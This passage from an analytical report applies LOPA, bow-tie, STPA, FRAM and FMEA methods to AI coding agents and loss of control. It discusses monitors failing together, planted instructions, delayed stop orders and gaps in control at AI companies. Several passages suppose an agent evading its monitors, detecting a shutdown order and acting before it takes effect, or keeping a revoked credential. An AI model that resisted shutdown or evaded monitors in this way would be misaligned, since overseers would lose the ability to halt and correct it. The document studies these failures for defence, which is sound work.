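or one in a hundred years. A company that tolerates 0.05 a year, one event in twenty years, would approve this design easily.

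The multiplication assumes that the session monitor is no more likely than usual to miss a command that the command monitor has just missed. Suppose instead that 10% of each monitor's misses have a cause that defeats both. Each monitor still misses 1% of the attempts, so a separate test of either one gives the same result as before. But the chance that both miss is now

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.00108.

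At 100 attempts a year, this comes to about 0.11 harmful events a year, or one every nine years. That is roughly eleven times the rate expected if the safeguards failed independently, and more than twice the company's limit. The first term, which represents the shared cause, accounts for over 90% of the total.

The same formula gives the effect of other changes:

| Arrangement | Harmful events a year |
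|---|---|
| Two monitors, no shared cause | 0.01 |
| Two monitors, 10% of misses shared | 0.11 |
| Three monitors, 10% of misses shared by all three | 0.10 |
| Two monitors, 1% of misses shared | 0.02 |
| Two monitors, all misses shared | 1 |

Adding a third monitor of the same kind barely reduces the frequency. A team that multiplied the failure probabilities out of habit would report a hundredfold reduction, which would be correct only if the three monitors were independent. The team would do far better to keep two monitors and find out why they miss the same commands.

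A team can measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same attempts and counting how many commands get past both, but the test must be large. If the monitors share 10% of their misses, a test of 1,000 attempts would produce about one double miss on average, and about a third of such tests would produce none. The team would need roughly 3,000 attempts for a 96% chance of seeing at least one. Finding no double misses in a few hundred attempts therefore doesn't show that the monitors are independent.

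### Why related monitors may fail together

A timeout in the model service is the simplest kind of shared cause, and the company could remove it by making commands wait until a monitor has responded. A shared cause is harder to remove when both monitors are built on the same model, or on models with similar training. If the models never learned in training that a certain command can send data out of the sandbox, both monitors will probably allow that command. The same false explanation, such as a code comment saying that the customer has already approved the change, may also mislead both monitors.

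If the agent also uses the same model, the monitor fails the test of independence from the cause as well. The agent may propose a command because it wrongly judges the command to be within the task, and a monitor with the same weaknesses may well make the same mistake instead of catching it.

Attackers increase the overlap between the two monitors' misses. The invented figures treat the 100 attempts as separate draws with fixed odds, but attackers adapt. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives the example of a phishing attacker who learns from a hundred failed messages before writing the next. Similarly, an outsider who finds a wording that fools both monitors can put it in every repository within reach. The shared portion of misses could then rise far above 10% in a week, even though neither monitor had changed.

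The size of the overlap in real products is uncertain. A company can't infer the figure for its own monitors from the experiments on related agents that Pan and colleagues cite, so it would have to measure the overlap.

### Developers who filled in bow-ties

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had dealt with the risks of an agent product. In interviews of about an hour, each developer drew a bow-tie diagram on a shared online whiteboard for one risk their team had tried to reduce. They put the risk in the middle, added its causes and preventive controls, then added its consequences and the controls that reduce them. For each control, the interviewer asked what difficulties and trade-offs the team had faced.

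Many of the controls restricted the agents directly. Fifteen developers limited their agents to predetermined actions, responses or formats, eight limited the agents' tools, and seven required a person to confirm or revise what the agents did. Fourteen checked the agents' work for errors, often with a second model. Eleven filtered the data going into or out of the agents, and nine controlled which data and tools the agents could reach. For example, one developer did not let an agent combine a confidential sales database with Google Search, which would have sent the data outside.

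The difficulties the developers described correspond closely to the columns of a safeguard trace. Ten developers struggled to assess risks at all, so they lacked good evidence that a control was sufficient. One of them, whose agent handled legal and compliance questions, had almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their job. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's own team did not consider a priority, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround.

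Seventeen of the 35 worried about the reliability of the controls themselves, many of which also ran on language models. One called such a control "another point of failure". This is the closest the interviews come to the problem of shared causes, but unreliable controls could still fail independently. If two monitors did so, the simple multiplication above would hold. It is misleading when monitors err on the same commands. Lee and colleagues recorded what developers feared but did not measure how often an agent and its monitor failed together.

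The interviews also provide little evidence about the bow-tie as a method. Lee and colleagues used it to prompt discussion with developers and did not compare it with a worksheet or an unstructured conversation. All the developers worked for one company and had experience with such risks, and the findings depend on their own accounts. Developers do seem able to fill in a simple bow-tie in less than an hour, but it is unknown whether the diagram led anyone to a hazard or gap they had previously missed.

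### A bow-tie for loss of control

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* applies the diagram to a much larger danger. In the middle, people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. The causes are unexpected new capabilities, rapid self-improvement and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. The preventive barriers on the left are red-teaming, limits on computing power and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. On the right, the agent pursues its own goals, acquires resources and causes a global catastrophe. The barriers there are internationally coordinated shutdown, human oversight and a prepared incident response.

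Several barriers in the example would be hard to credit in a LOPA, though it is only a brief illustration in a table. Red-teaming and interpretability tools can reveal a problem, but they prevent harm only if someone is obliged to act on the results. Human oversight appears on the right of the bow-tie, as a way to limit damage after people have lost effective control. By then, oversight has probably failed already, and coordinated shutdown may have failed with it. Both would need considerable explanation to pass the test of independence.

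An advantage of the plain diagram is that it reveals these faults without any probability estimates. A team could trace each barrier, ask who has the authority to order a shutdown and when they last rehearsed one, and find a lot to fix.

### Can a team use numbers without failure rates?

LOPA requires a frequency for the cause. A plant engineer can look up how often a type of valve sticks, but no comparable record exists for deceptive alignment.

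Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) favour numerical estimates but take this objection seriously in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely and how severe accidents would be by following the paths from hazard to harm. Nuclear engineers use it to calculate the chance of damage to a reactor core by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps, valves and generators. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that a modern AI model does not divide into parts in this way, may change with each round of training, and can fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running.

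Their answer is to use wide bands, often orders of magnitude, in place of precise probabilities. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the opportunities its surroundings give it, then trace how each could lead to harm. They assign every path a band for likelihood and another for severity, and record the evidence and assumptions. There are six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and nine of likelihood. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card. For likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest this formula:

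P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misuse occurs)

Unlike a simple LOPA, the formula makes each step conditional on the one before, which is the right way to handle dependence if the assessors can estimate the conditional values. The formula suits cases of misuse, such as a criminal using a model to write malware, but it fits the coding agent's shortcuts less well because the agent deletes the files without anyone misusing it.

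Bands avoid the false precision of a figure like 0.0013, but the uncertainty grows quickly when they are multiplied. If the top of each band is ten times the bottom, multiplying three bands gives a range whose top is a thousand times its bottom. The result might be anywhere from one event in ten years to one in ten thousand years, and a release decision could go either way within that range.

When there are no records, assessors can ask experts for estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a study by Murray (2025) in which cybersecurity specialists saw increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve and estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. These estimates link a test score to a probability of real harm, which capability thresholds do not, but they rest entirely on the specialists'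 judgement about attacks that may not yet have happened.

The same survey gives general reasons for estimating risk numerically. Numbers let decision-makers compare different dangers, and they show which step of a path contributes most to the risk, so a team knows where to add protection. Analysts can also use them to state how unsure they are, and can correct an estimate when new evidence arrives. But the survey warns that people give a number too much weight merely because it looks precise.

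LOPA's record in industry suggests this warning deserves attention. After an accident at the Buncefield fuel depot in Britain, operators of similar sites submitted LOPA studies of tank overfilling to the regulator, HSE. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of them in detail. Most used some data that was inappropriate or highly uncertain. Some handled dependence between causes and safeguards inconsistently. Others split a cause into several errors and assumed these were independent, which may have made the estimated frequencies unrealistically low. One study used a limit of one in a million without stating what the risk was or whom it affected.

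Human error strongly influenced the results in all seven studies, and it has no well-defined failure rate either. Yet most of the studies did not test how sensitive their results were to their assumptions. Chambers and colleagues worked only from the documents, so they may have misread some sites. But the studies covered tanks, gauges and alarms, which engineers understand far better than they understand language models, so a developer should not expect its first attempts to go more smoothly.

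LOPA may still be useful despite the weaknesses the review found in the numbers. Most of the studies came from consultants, who generally recommended high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling, and Chambers and colleagues thought this wise given those weaknesses. Process Improvement Institute's *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle*, from a consultancy that works with LOPA, claims that the method gives only an order-of-magnitude answer, and only if the team follows the rules. For most scenarios, the paper favours the judgement of the hazard-analysis team.

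The objection about failure rates therefore seems decisive for some AI hazards but weak for others. For the coding agent, the company can base its estimates on attempted commands in its logs and on thousands of test commands run past its monitors. These estimates will be imperfect, since the test commands may be easier to catch than real ones. For deceptive alignment, the company has no events to count, so a figure would mostly reflect how worried the assessors were. A team is better off tracing the safeguards against it without estimating a frequency.

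Even for the coding agent, the most useful number may be an upper bound. The survey reproduces a sequence of methods from the risk analyst Paté-Cornell, which starts with naming the hazard and the worst case, moves to a plausible upper bound, and ends with best estimates and full probability curves. A team that doesn't know how many misses its two monitors share can assume they share all of them and count the monitors as one. The estimate then becomes 100 × 0.01, or one harmful event a year, which is twenty times the company's limit. The company must then either show that the monitors fail separately or add a different kind of safeguard.

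The upload block, by contrast, is ordinary software that stops data from being sent out, whatever a file says. According to the survey, industries from nuclear power to finance combine probabilities with fixed requirements like this, which apply however rare analysts think an accident is. Fixed restrictions do make an agent less useful. Twelve of the developers Lee and colleagues interviewed described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance, and one said that every limit on the tools made them less valuable. A product team therefore has a reason to prefer another monitor, particularly if its LOPA multiplies in the new monitor's miss rate as though the monitors failed independently.

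## Analysing control and feedback: STPA and its trials on AI companies

A layers of protection analysis treats each safeguard as either working or failing, which can be too simple when a safeguard depends on people. A monitor may flag a dangerous session and an engineer may decide to stop it, both correctly, yet the order may reach the agent after it has deleted the files. Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find problems like this. They treat safety as a control problem, in which people and machines give commands, learn what happened and adjust.

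Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for the method, argue for it with accidents in which no part seems to have failed. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the engines as soon as the spacecraft touched the ground. Sensors on the legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, so the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In another case, Washington State's ferries came to a standstill because a rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, and the ferries' motion triggered it.

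One of their examples fits less well. An aircraft battery malfunctioned, which also cut power to the system that should have cleared the smoke. A component did fail in this case, and a team tracing safeguards on a bow-tie diagram could have found the shared cause.

### The four steps

The team first agrees on the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss is anything that people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable, such as a death or a leaked secret. A hazard has to be a state of the system. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but a wind blowing towards the city is not, because nobody at the plant can control it. For the coding agent, the losses include deleted data and stolen access keys, and the hazard is that the agent acts outside its task.

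Leveson and Thomas advise teams to list about seven to ten hazards and not to name individual parts in them. "Brake failure" is a cause, and a team that begins with it may overlook other reasons a vehicle doesn't slow down. The team then turns each hazard into a constraint. For example, the agent must stay within its task, and if it leaves the task, somebody must notice and limit the damage.

Next, the team draws a control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and who reports to whom. Arrows pointing down are commands and arrows pointing up are feedback. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. It has a process model (its beliefs about whatever it controls) and a control algorithm (its rules for deciding what to do). The arrows show only which messages can pass, so a command arrow doesn't mean that anyone obeys the command.

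Missing feedback can cause trouble by itself. In one example from the handbook, pilots kept breaking the brake pedals of a flight simulator at the University of Graz, though the same pedals did not break in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so the pilots pressed harder and longer than necessary. Stronger pedals would have stopped the breakages, but the feedback would still have been missing.

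For the coding agent, suppose the session monitor blocks commands that are clearly outside the task and sends doubtful sessions to a duty engineer at the company, who can stop the agent. The control structure, set out as a table, might look like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The agent | Set the task, approve changes, cancel | The agent's report and the list of changed files |
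| Duty engineer | The agent | Stop the agent, release it again | Alerts from the session monitor |
| Agent | The customer's repository | Edit files, run programs | Output of the programs, test results |

The table shows a weakness. The engineer who sees the alerts may not know whether the customer wanted the files deleted, and the customer, who knows what the task should include, never sees the alerts.

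In the third step, the team looks for circumstances in which each command would be unsafe. The table below applies the four types of unsafe control action to the engineer's stop order.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The engineer does not stop the agent while it is deleting files outside the repository |
| Wrongly given | The engineer stops the agent halfway through converting the customer's database, which leaves the data unusable |
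| Mistimed | The engineer stops the agent after it has deleted the files |
| Wrong duration | The engineer releases the agent before anyone has removed the planted instruction it was following |

Each entry has to include the circumstances, because they determine whether a stop order is safe. It must describe the true circumstances, not the engineer's beliefs about them, since mistaken beliefs belong among the causes in the next step. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but this applies only to commands already in the diagram. If the team left out the customer's ability to cancel the task, nobody will examine a late cancellation.

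Finally, the team writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a sound command might not take effect. The engineer might follow a bad rule, hold a false belief or get poor information. The command might not reach the agent, or the agent might not respond as expected.

### An order that arrives after the damage

Suppose the agent runs short of disk space and starts deleting files through a link that leads out of the repository. The session monitor finds the session doubtful and raises an alert. These are the longest delays before the agent stops:

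| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The monitor waits to send its alerts in a batch | 5 |
| The engineer reads the session | 4 |
| The engineer asks the customer whether the deletions belong to the task | 6 |
| The agent finishes its current command before it obeys | 1 |

The order can therefore take 16 minutes. An agent that runs 20 commands a minute will have run 320 by then, and a single command can delete a folder. No component has failed, since the monitor raised the right alert, the engineer made the right decision and the agent followed the order. The longer delays also have good reasons, as batches spare the engineer constant interruptions and the call to the customer guards against an order that ruins half-finished work.

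The team can work back from the mistimed order and write several scenarios. The company's rules may require the call even when the agent is deleting files. The engineer may think there is time because her screen shows the session as it was five minutes ago. The stop order may wait behind an unusually long command. Or the order may arrive promptly, but a background job the agent started keeps deleting files after the agent has stopped.

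Even if the engineer decided instantly and called nobody, the batch and the last command could still take six minutes, during which the agent could run 120 commands. The company could instead hold the agent as soon as the monitor raises an alert, and let it continue only when the engineer releases it. If she decided slowly, the customer would then lose time instead of files. But with 50 false alarms a day and ten minutes for each, customers would wait more than eight hours a day in total, and tired engineers might start releasing agents without reading the alerts. Holding only the commands that can't be undone, such as deletions, would reduce the waiting.

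A HAZOP team could also find the late order by applying the guide word "late" to it, but only if the team first treated the engineer's decision as part of the design. The worksheet rows on network access and approvals did not include her. An STPA team has to put her in the diagram because she gives the order, and then has to work out what she knows and when.

### Published policies read as a design

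Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied similar loops inside an AI company. They modelled a generic developer whose staff use a coding agent with write access to the company's own code. They assumed substantial safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of code and sandboxes for at least some agents. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm, so a stop order that always works but takes too long can still qualify.

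They chose three methods for analysing problems that arise between parts of a system. They did not choose HAZOP, FMEA or bow-tie diagrams. A bow-tie diagram is built around a single central event, and people may lose control too gradually for there to be one.

Carlucci and colleagues used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to examine what companies publish. Fleming set out this method in a 2015 MIT thesis. Engineers normally apply it to a concept of operations, an early description of who will run a system and how. AI developers publish no such document, so the researchers wrote one from safety frameworks, risk reports, model documentation and laws. They then checked whether each control loop was complete, whether someone held each safety responsibility and whether the controllers could coordinate.

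The analysis had two passes. In the first, the analysts used only the companies' own publications and enacted law. If these did not mention a practice, they recorded it as absent rather than guessing, unless it was so common that the omission would not suggest a company lacked it. In the second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with outside research, whistleblowers' accounts and press investigations, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. Each requirement marked "unknown" becomes something for the developer to disclose.

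The first pass produced a model with 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and about 50 gaps. The published record was fairly detailed about the machinery of enforcement, such as access controls, monitors and code review. It was much thinner about who runs that machinery. Four control actions had no named executor:

- keeping the policy on which sensitive resources the model can access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California law requires;
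- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it falls;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The third is the company-wide equivalent of the duty engineer's stop order. If nobody knows who is allowed to give it, the delay could be far longer than 16 minutes.

The sources also describe four mechanisms that enforce rules, including the sandbox and the list of commands an agent may run without asking, but they don't identify who writes and updates the rules. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may not notice when many small exceptions together have made the sandbox useless.

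Carlucci and colleagues report another imbalance: a named officer can expand deployment by authorising temporary use before a full audit, but nobody has matching authority to reduce it. Their own table weakens this finding because it lists the same officer as able to restrict the scope of deployment. The table does not undermine their narrower point that no named person can pause a model already in use.

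Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in the published record does not establish a gap in practice, since a company may have an owner for each task and not say so. Combining several companies into one description can also hide gaps, because if one developer names an owner for a task and another doesn't, the combined description still has an owner.

### Delayed intervention inside the company

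For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a much simpler diagram, with the company's code at the bottom and three controllers above it (a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the coding agent). They defined six losses and eight hazards, and their table lists 22 ways seven commands could be unsafe.

Carlucci and colleagues single out the case where the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output. In four of their scenarios this happens because the team has to follow a slow procedure before it can act, the warning is delayed or lost, the warning goes unnoticed among routine data, or automated systems have already picked up the harmful code when the order to stop arrives. Such delays are plausible, because they cite OpenAI as monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic but with a 30-minute delay before review, in which time their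 hypothetical agent would issue 600 commands.

In some of the other scenarios, an order would fail even if it were given promptly. Shutting the agent down may require its cooperation, or the agent may detect the order and act before it takes effect. An engineer may reduce the agent's permissions while the agent keeps using a credential it received earlier.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* claims that the method improves traceability, finds causes that unstructured methods may miss and lets language models do more of the work. In Carlucci and colleagues' tables, a reader can trace a scenario to an unsafe command, then to a hazard and a loss. But one of their hazards is that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect and intervene, and the tables don't link the late stop order to it, although that order is the most obvious example.

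### How sound safeguards wear away

A company's control structure can be complete and still deteriorate in daily use. Carlucci and colleagues studied this with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which they take from a 2012 book by Hollnagel. Analysts describe the work as a set of functions, such as writing code or reviewing it. For each function they record up to six aspects: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, the resources it uses, what regulates it and its time limits. Two functions are connected when the output of one serves as an input, resource or other non-output aspect of the second. The analysts then consider what happens when several functions vary at once, each within its acceptable range.

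The model of the AI company has six functions. Four are everyday activities: a developer works with the agent, the agent writes code, reviewers approve the code, and a monitoring team checks the sessions. The other two supply the policies and the computing infrastructure. Carlucci and colleagues derived four patterns from the connections between these functions.

Safeguards can weaken together over time. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures drive them all, so these pressures are also a shared cause of failure. A team that tested its monitors only at release would miss this.

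A new model can immediately create a gap in monitoring, because the monitors are still configured for the old one. Over time, the agent's own work can become the standard for judging later work. It writes tests and documentation, reviewers get used to them, and the agent reads them as background for its next task. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests that should catch it may develop the same bias.

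In the fourth pattern, the reviewer reads the agent's explanation together with its code, and may then check whether the code does what the explanation claims instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues expect this even from careful reviewers with enough time. Monitoring may not help, because it takes place after the session, and the reviewer may have accepted the code before the risk score arrives.

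They dropped two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. This is useful to know because a method that turned every idea into a finding would deserve less trust.

FRAM needed some adaptation. Analysts usually assume that technology varies little, which is untrue of an AI agent. They are also supposed to observe people at work, but Carlucci and colleagues had to rely on published descriptions of how the work should be done. Finally, analysts using FRAM assume that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so the method doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. This is slightly inconsistent with Carlucci and colleagues' decision to set HAZOP aside partly because it was unsuited to adversaries.

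### How much the study establishes

Carlucci and colleagues relied on public sources and acknowledge that they have not confirmed that any of the hazards occurs at a real company. They expect that other analysts using the same sources would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They used language models in all three methods, for tasks such as generating candidate scenarios and suggesting FRAM patterns. They checked the output but warn that using the models may have skewed what they considered. They also chose not to rank the findings, because estimates based on the public record would look better founded than they are.

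Carlucci and colleagues also claim that tests of the model alone would not have revealed these findings. This seems right, since no test of a model can show that nobody has the job of reporting incidents. But STECA may not be necessary to notice this. They did not give the same documents to an experienced team without the three methods, which might have found many of the same gaps.

Only developers have the figures needed to confirm the drift. Carlucci and colleagues suggest using the time from alert to intervention, the number and age of exceptions to the sandbox rules, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. Because some of these figures could help an attacker, they propose that developers publish summaries and give the full data to a designated auditor in confidence.

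### Prompts for finding loss of control

Six months earlier, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) had used STPA to classify the ways people could lose control of an AI system. STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA. The paper examines a simple loop in which people control a system that contains an AI, and lists problems that AI could cause in each part of the loop: the people's rules, their beliefs, the system itself, and the channels for commands and feedback. A team can use the resulting table as prompts when it writes loss scenarios, much as a HAZOP team uses guide words.

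Several of the prompts would help explain a late stop order. If an AI acts faster than people can respond, they have to predict what it will do, and may predict badly. They may know that they should shut the system down but hesitate because their organisation depends on it. Barrett and colleagues also describe slow decay, in which people relax a rule after a period without accidents that was due more to luck than to safety. They recommend regular audits and a review of every change, to catch the decay before it leads to an accident.

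In the worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and report planned bombings. Human controllers check samples of both reported and unreported chats. One unsafe control action is taking an inadequate agent out of service too late, which could happen because of the sampling. If one unreported chat in a million concerned a bomb plot, a sample of 1,000 would almost never contain one, so the feedback would be reassuring even if the agent had missed every plot.

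Other prompts are too broad to help much. Several rows give "agency" or "deception" as the AI's underlying characteristic, without identifying anything a team could inspect.

Barrett and colleagues covered only the operating phase and left out managers, regulators and systems with several interacting agents. They did not compare their table with other methods and do not claim it is complete. Fillingham worked on both this study and the one of June 2026, so the two studies' agreement about late intervention is not independent confirmation. Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether the approach would work for much more advanced AI. They argue that if no effective control structure is possible for a system, trying to draw one could at least show its designers that they should not build it.

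### What the extra hazards cost

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They teach the method and refer readers to workshops devoted to it for the evidence, so direct comparisons by others would be more convincing. Still, the late stop order is a serious hazard that arises even when every part works as intended, and an FMEA of the agent's components could easily miss it.

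The workload is clearer in Carlucci and colleagues' own work. Seven commands led to about 250 scenarios, which they found far too detailed to work with. A language model sorted these into what they call approximately 30 general types, though their table lists 35. At the same rate, the 21 control relationships in their STECA model would yield about 750 scenarios. A language model can write these in minutes, but somebody who knows the product still has to check them. At five minutes each, 250 scenarios take about 21 hours and 750 take more than 60.

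Sorting the scenarios into types shortens the list but can remove useful detail. The invented company could work out which procedure to change from "the engineer spends six minutes contacting the customer", but not from the type "procedural delay".

The long list is also unranked. An STPA team considers the worst case and assumes that existing safeguards may not work, which is sensible when looking for hazards but doesn't help the team decide what to fix first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to. But in Carlucci and colleagues' list, all eight hazards can damage the company's reputation and seven can lead to people losing control of its code or infrastructure, so this ranking would barely distinguish them.

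The results also depend on where the analysts draw the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas leave this to the analyst and recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary around the AI company, so their list covers the company's losses, such as loss of revenue, legal standing and control of its own code, but not deaths outside the company. They reason that society is a separate, higher-level stakeholder and that mixing the two would make the analysis too diffuse. That is defensible for a study of internal use, but a release review that copied the list would leave out many of the people it is supposed to protect.

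The boundary also matters for the coding agent. If the company draws it around its own servers, the stop order counts as successful once the agent stops, even though the customer's automatic test run may go on executing the agent's code for another half hour. The team will see this only if the diagram includes the customer's test system. The company doesn't run that system, but it can withdraw a proposed change, which gives it enough control to justify including the test system.

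A small team need not analyse everything at once. According to Leveson and Thomas, an analysis can begin with one controller, one command and one thing to control. The invented company could start with the few commands that have to work quickly, such as stopping the agent, revoking its keys and withdrawing a change, and time each one in a drill.

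## Experiments that compare methods and teams

The invented company could analyse its coding agent with any of the methods described so far. Knowing how many hazards each method misses would help it choose, but nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards to check against. Researchers instead give the same system to two groups and see how far their hazard lists agree, or they compare a list with incidents reported later.

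When one of two groups records a real hazard that the other does not, the other group's list is incomplete. Agreement is less informative, because both groups may have overlooked the same hazard.

### Two methods in one clinic

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, applied SWIFT and a hospital version of FMEA in separate workshops to the same north London service, in which pharmacists monitor patients taking the anticoagulant warfarin. Each workshop had five participants: three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. No participant attended both workshops or had used either method before. The same two experienced facilitators led both workshops on one day and worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks.

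The SWIFT group listed 61 risks in two hours. The FMEA group listed 72 in six hours, including a half-hour lunch. Two of the researchers then compared the lists and counted some pairs as partial matches, for example when one group wrote that staff might be unaware of a patient's transport needs and the other wrote more generally that staff might not identify special requirements.

| Step in the clinic's work | SWIFT risks | Also in FMEA (full, partial) | FMEA risks | Also in SWIFT (full, partial) |
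|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the patient list | 16 | 3, 1 | 8 | 2, 1 |
| Invite the patient | 7 | 1, 2 | 12 | 2, 3 |
| Schedule the appointment | 5 | 0, 1 | 13 | 0, 1 |
| Obtain recent medical history | 13 | 6, 2 | 14 | 5, 4 |
| Measure how fast the blood clots | 5 | 4, 1 | 5 | 4, 0 |
| Decide the dose and next visit | 10 | 1, 4 | 8 | 1, 4 |
| Conclude the appointment | 5 | 2, 0 | 12 | 2, 1 |
| Total | 61 | 17, 11 | 72 | 16, 14 |

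The two sides of the table differ slightly because one group sometimes split a risk that the other recorded as a single entry. Each group found about a quarter of the risks the other found if only full matches count, and still less than half if partial matches are included. The groups agreed well on the blood test, a short technical step, but had no full matches on scheduling.

The two groups also disagreed about which risks were serious. The FMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of these fully matched a risk on the SWIFT list, five matched partially, and seven were missing, including the recording of a wrong dose. The SWIFT group chose three risks as the most important. Two of them appeared in the FMEA, but without a high rating.

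Potts and colleagues conclude that SWIFT seems less effective than FMEA for a clinical process. The experiment only weakly supports this, because the FMEA group had about three times as long. Per hour, the SWIFT group recorded more than twice as many risks, although the FMEA group also had to score its risks and decide which to pursue. The groups also had different members, so the method, the time or the participants could explain the difference. The participants' feedback is also inconclusive. According to the paper's text, only FMEA participants thought they had learned of new hazards, but according to its table, all five SWIFT participants did too. Nine of the ten participants wanted more time.

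Counting the matches required judgement. When the two researchers first compared the lists independently, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They later added a category for partial matches and settled the remaining cases by discussion.

### Estimating what both groups missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and making a second catch. If a third of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. The same reasoning applies to two lists of hazards:

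total ≈ list A × list B ÷ matches

In the clinic, the FMEA group found about 37% of the 61 risks on the SWIFT list, if partial matches count as half. If it also found 37% of all risks, its 72 risks would be 37% of a total of about 195. Counting matches from the FMEA list instead gives 23 matches and a total of about 191 (61 × 72 ÷ 23). Potts and colleagues used a version of this formula that corrects for small samples and got 190. The two lists together contain about 110 different risks, which would leave about 80 that neither group found.

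This figure depends heavily on how partial matches are counted. If only full matches count, the estimated total rises to about 270, and about 150 of those are missed. If every partial match counts in full, the total falls to about 150, with fewer than 50 missed.

The formula also rests on several assumptions:

- both groups are looking for risks in the same fixed set;
- the judges recognise every match and don't invent any;
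- every risk is equally easy to find;
- one group's finding a risk doesn't make the other group more likely to find it.

The last two assumptions are almost certainly false, which probably makes the estimate too low. Two teams will tend to find the same obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones. Suppose the coding agent has 100 hazards, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any of the 50 obvious ones but only a 10% chance of finding any of the 50 obscure ones. On average, each team finds 45 hazards, and 32.5 of them appear on both lists. The formula then gives 45 × 45 ÷ 32.5, or about 62. Since the two lists together contain 57 or 58 hazards, the teams would conclude that they had missed about five, when they had actually missed more than 40.

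The clinic's figures show signs of the same effect. Applying the simple formula to each of the seven steps and adding the results gives about 290 instead of 190. That total is unreliable because 130 of it comes from the scheduling step, where the estimate depends on a single partial match. Still, an increase is what one would expect if hazards were much harder to find in some steps than in others.

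The groups also came from the same institutions and professions and used the same diagram. The facilitators had heard the SWIFT group's answers before they led the FMEA workshop, though they tried not to let this affect them. Anything the groups share tends to add matches and so reduces the estimate.

The estimate will be too high if the two methods steer people towards different parts of the work, because the lists will then overlap less. It will also be too high if the judges fail to recognise a match, or if a list contains entries that aren't real hazards. In a particular case, these errors could outweigh the errors that make it too low, so the result isn't a guaranteed minimum.

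The estimate excludes hazards that the groups could not find because the diagram left them out. The clinic's diagram covered only work under the service's own control. Earlier incident investigations there had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but both lists largely omit it. Neither group mentioned hygiene, safe needle handling, or mismatches between the electronic record and the paper record that patients keep. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the procedure. Only a narrower entry, about understanding a new dose, reached the final list.

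If the invented company's diagram covered only its own servers, the overlap estimate could likewise be reassuring even though neither team had considered the customer's test system.

### Giving two teams the same method

The method and the people both changed in the warfarin clinic, but an earlier study by Shebl and colleagues kept the method fixed. In 2009 they recruited two teams from two large hospitals in the same English health service trust, and each team carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Potts and colleagues report that the teams mapped the process in much the same way, but only a small number of risks appeared on both lists. The teams also gave these shared risks different severity ratings.

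The two teams agreed on what happens on a ward but imagined different failures, which suggests that the choice of team matters even when the procedure is fixed. A company that repeats an FMEA with new people will probably get a rather different list of failures, even if the product hasn't changed.

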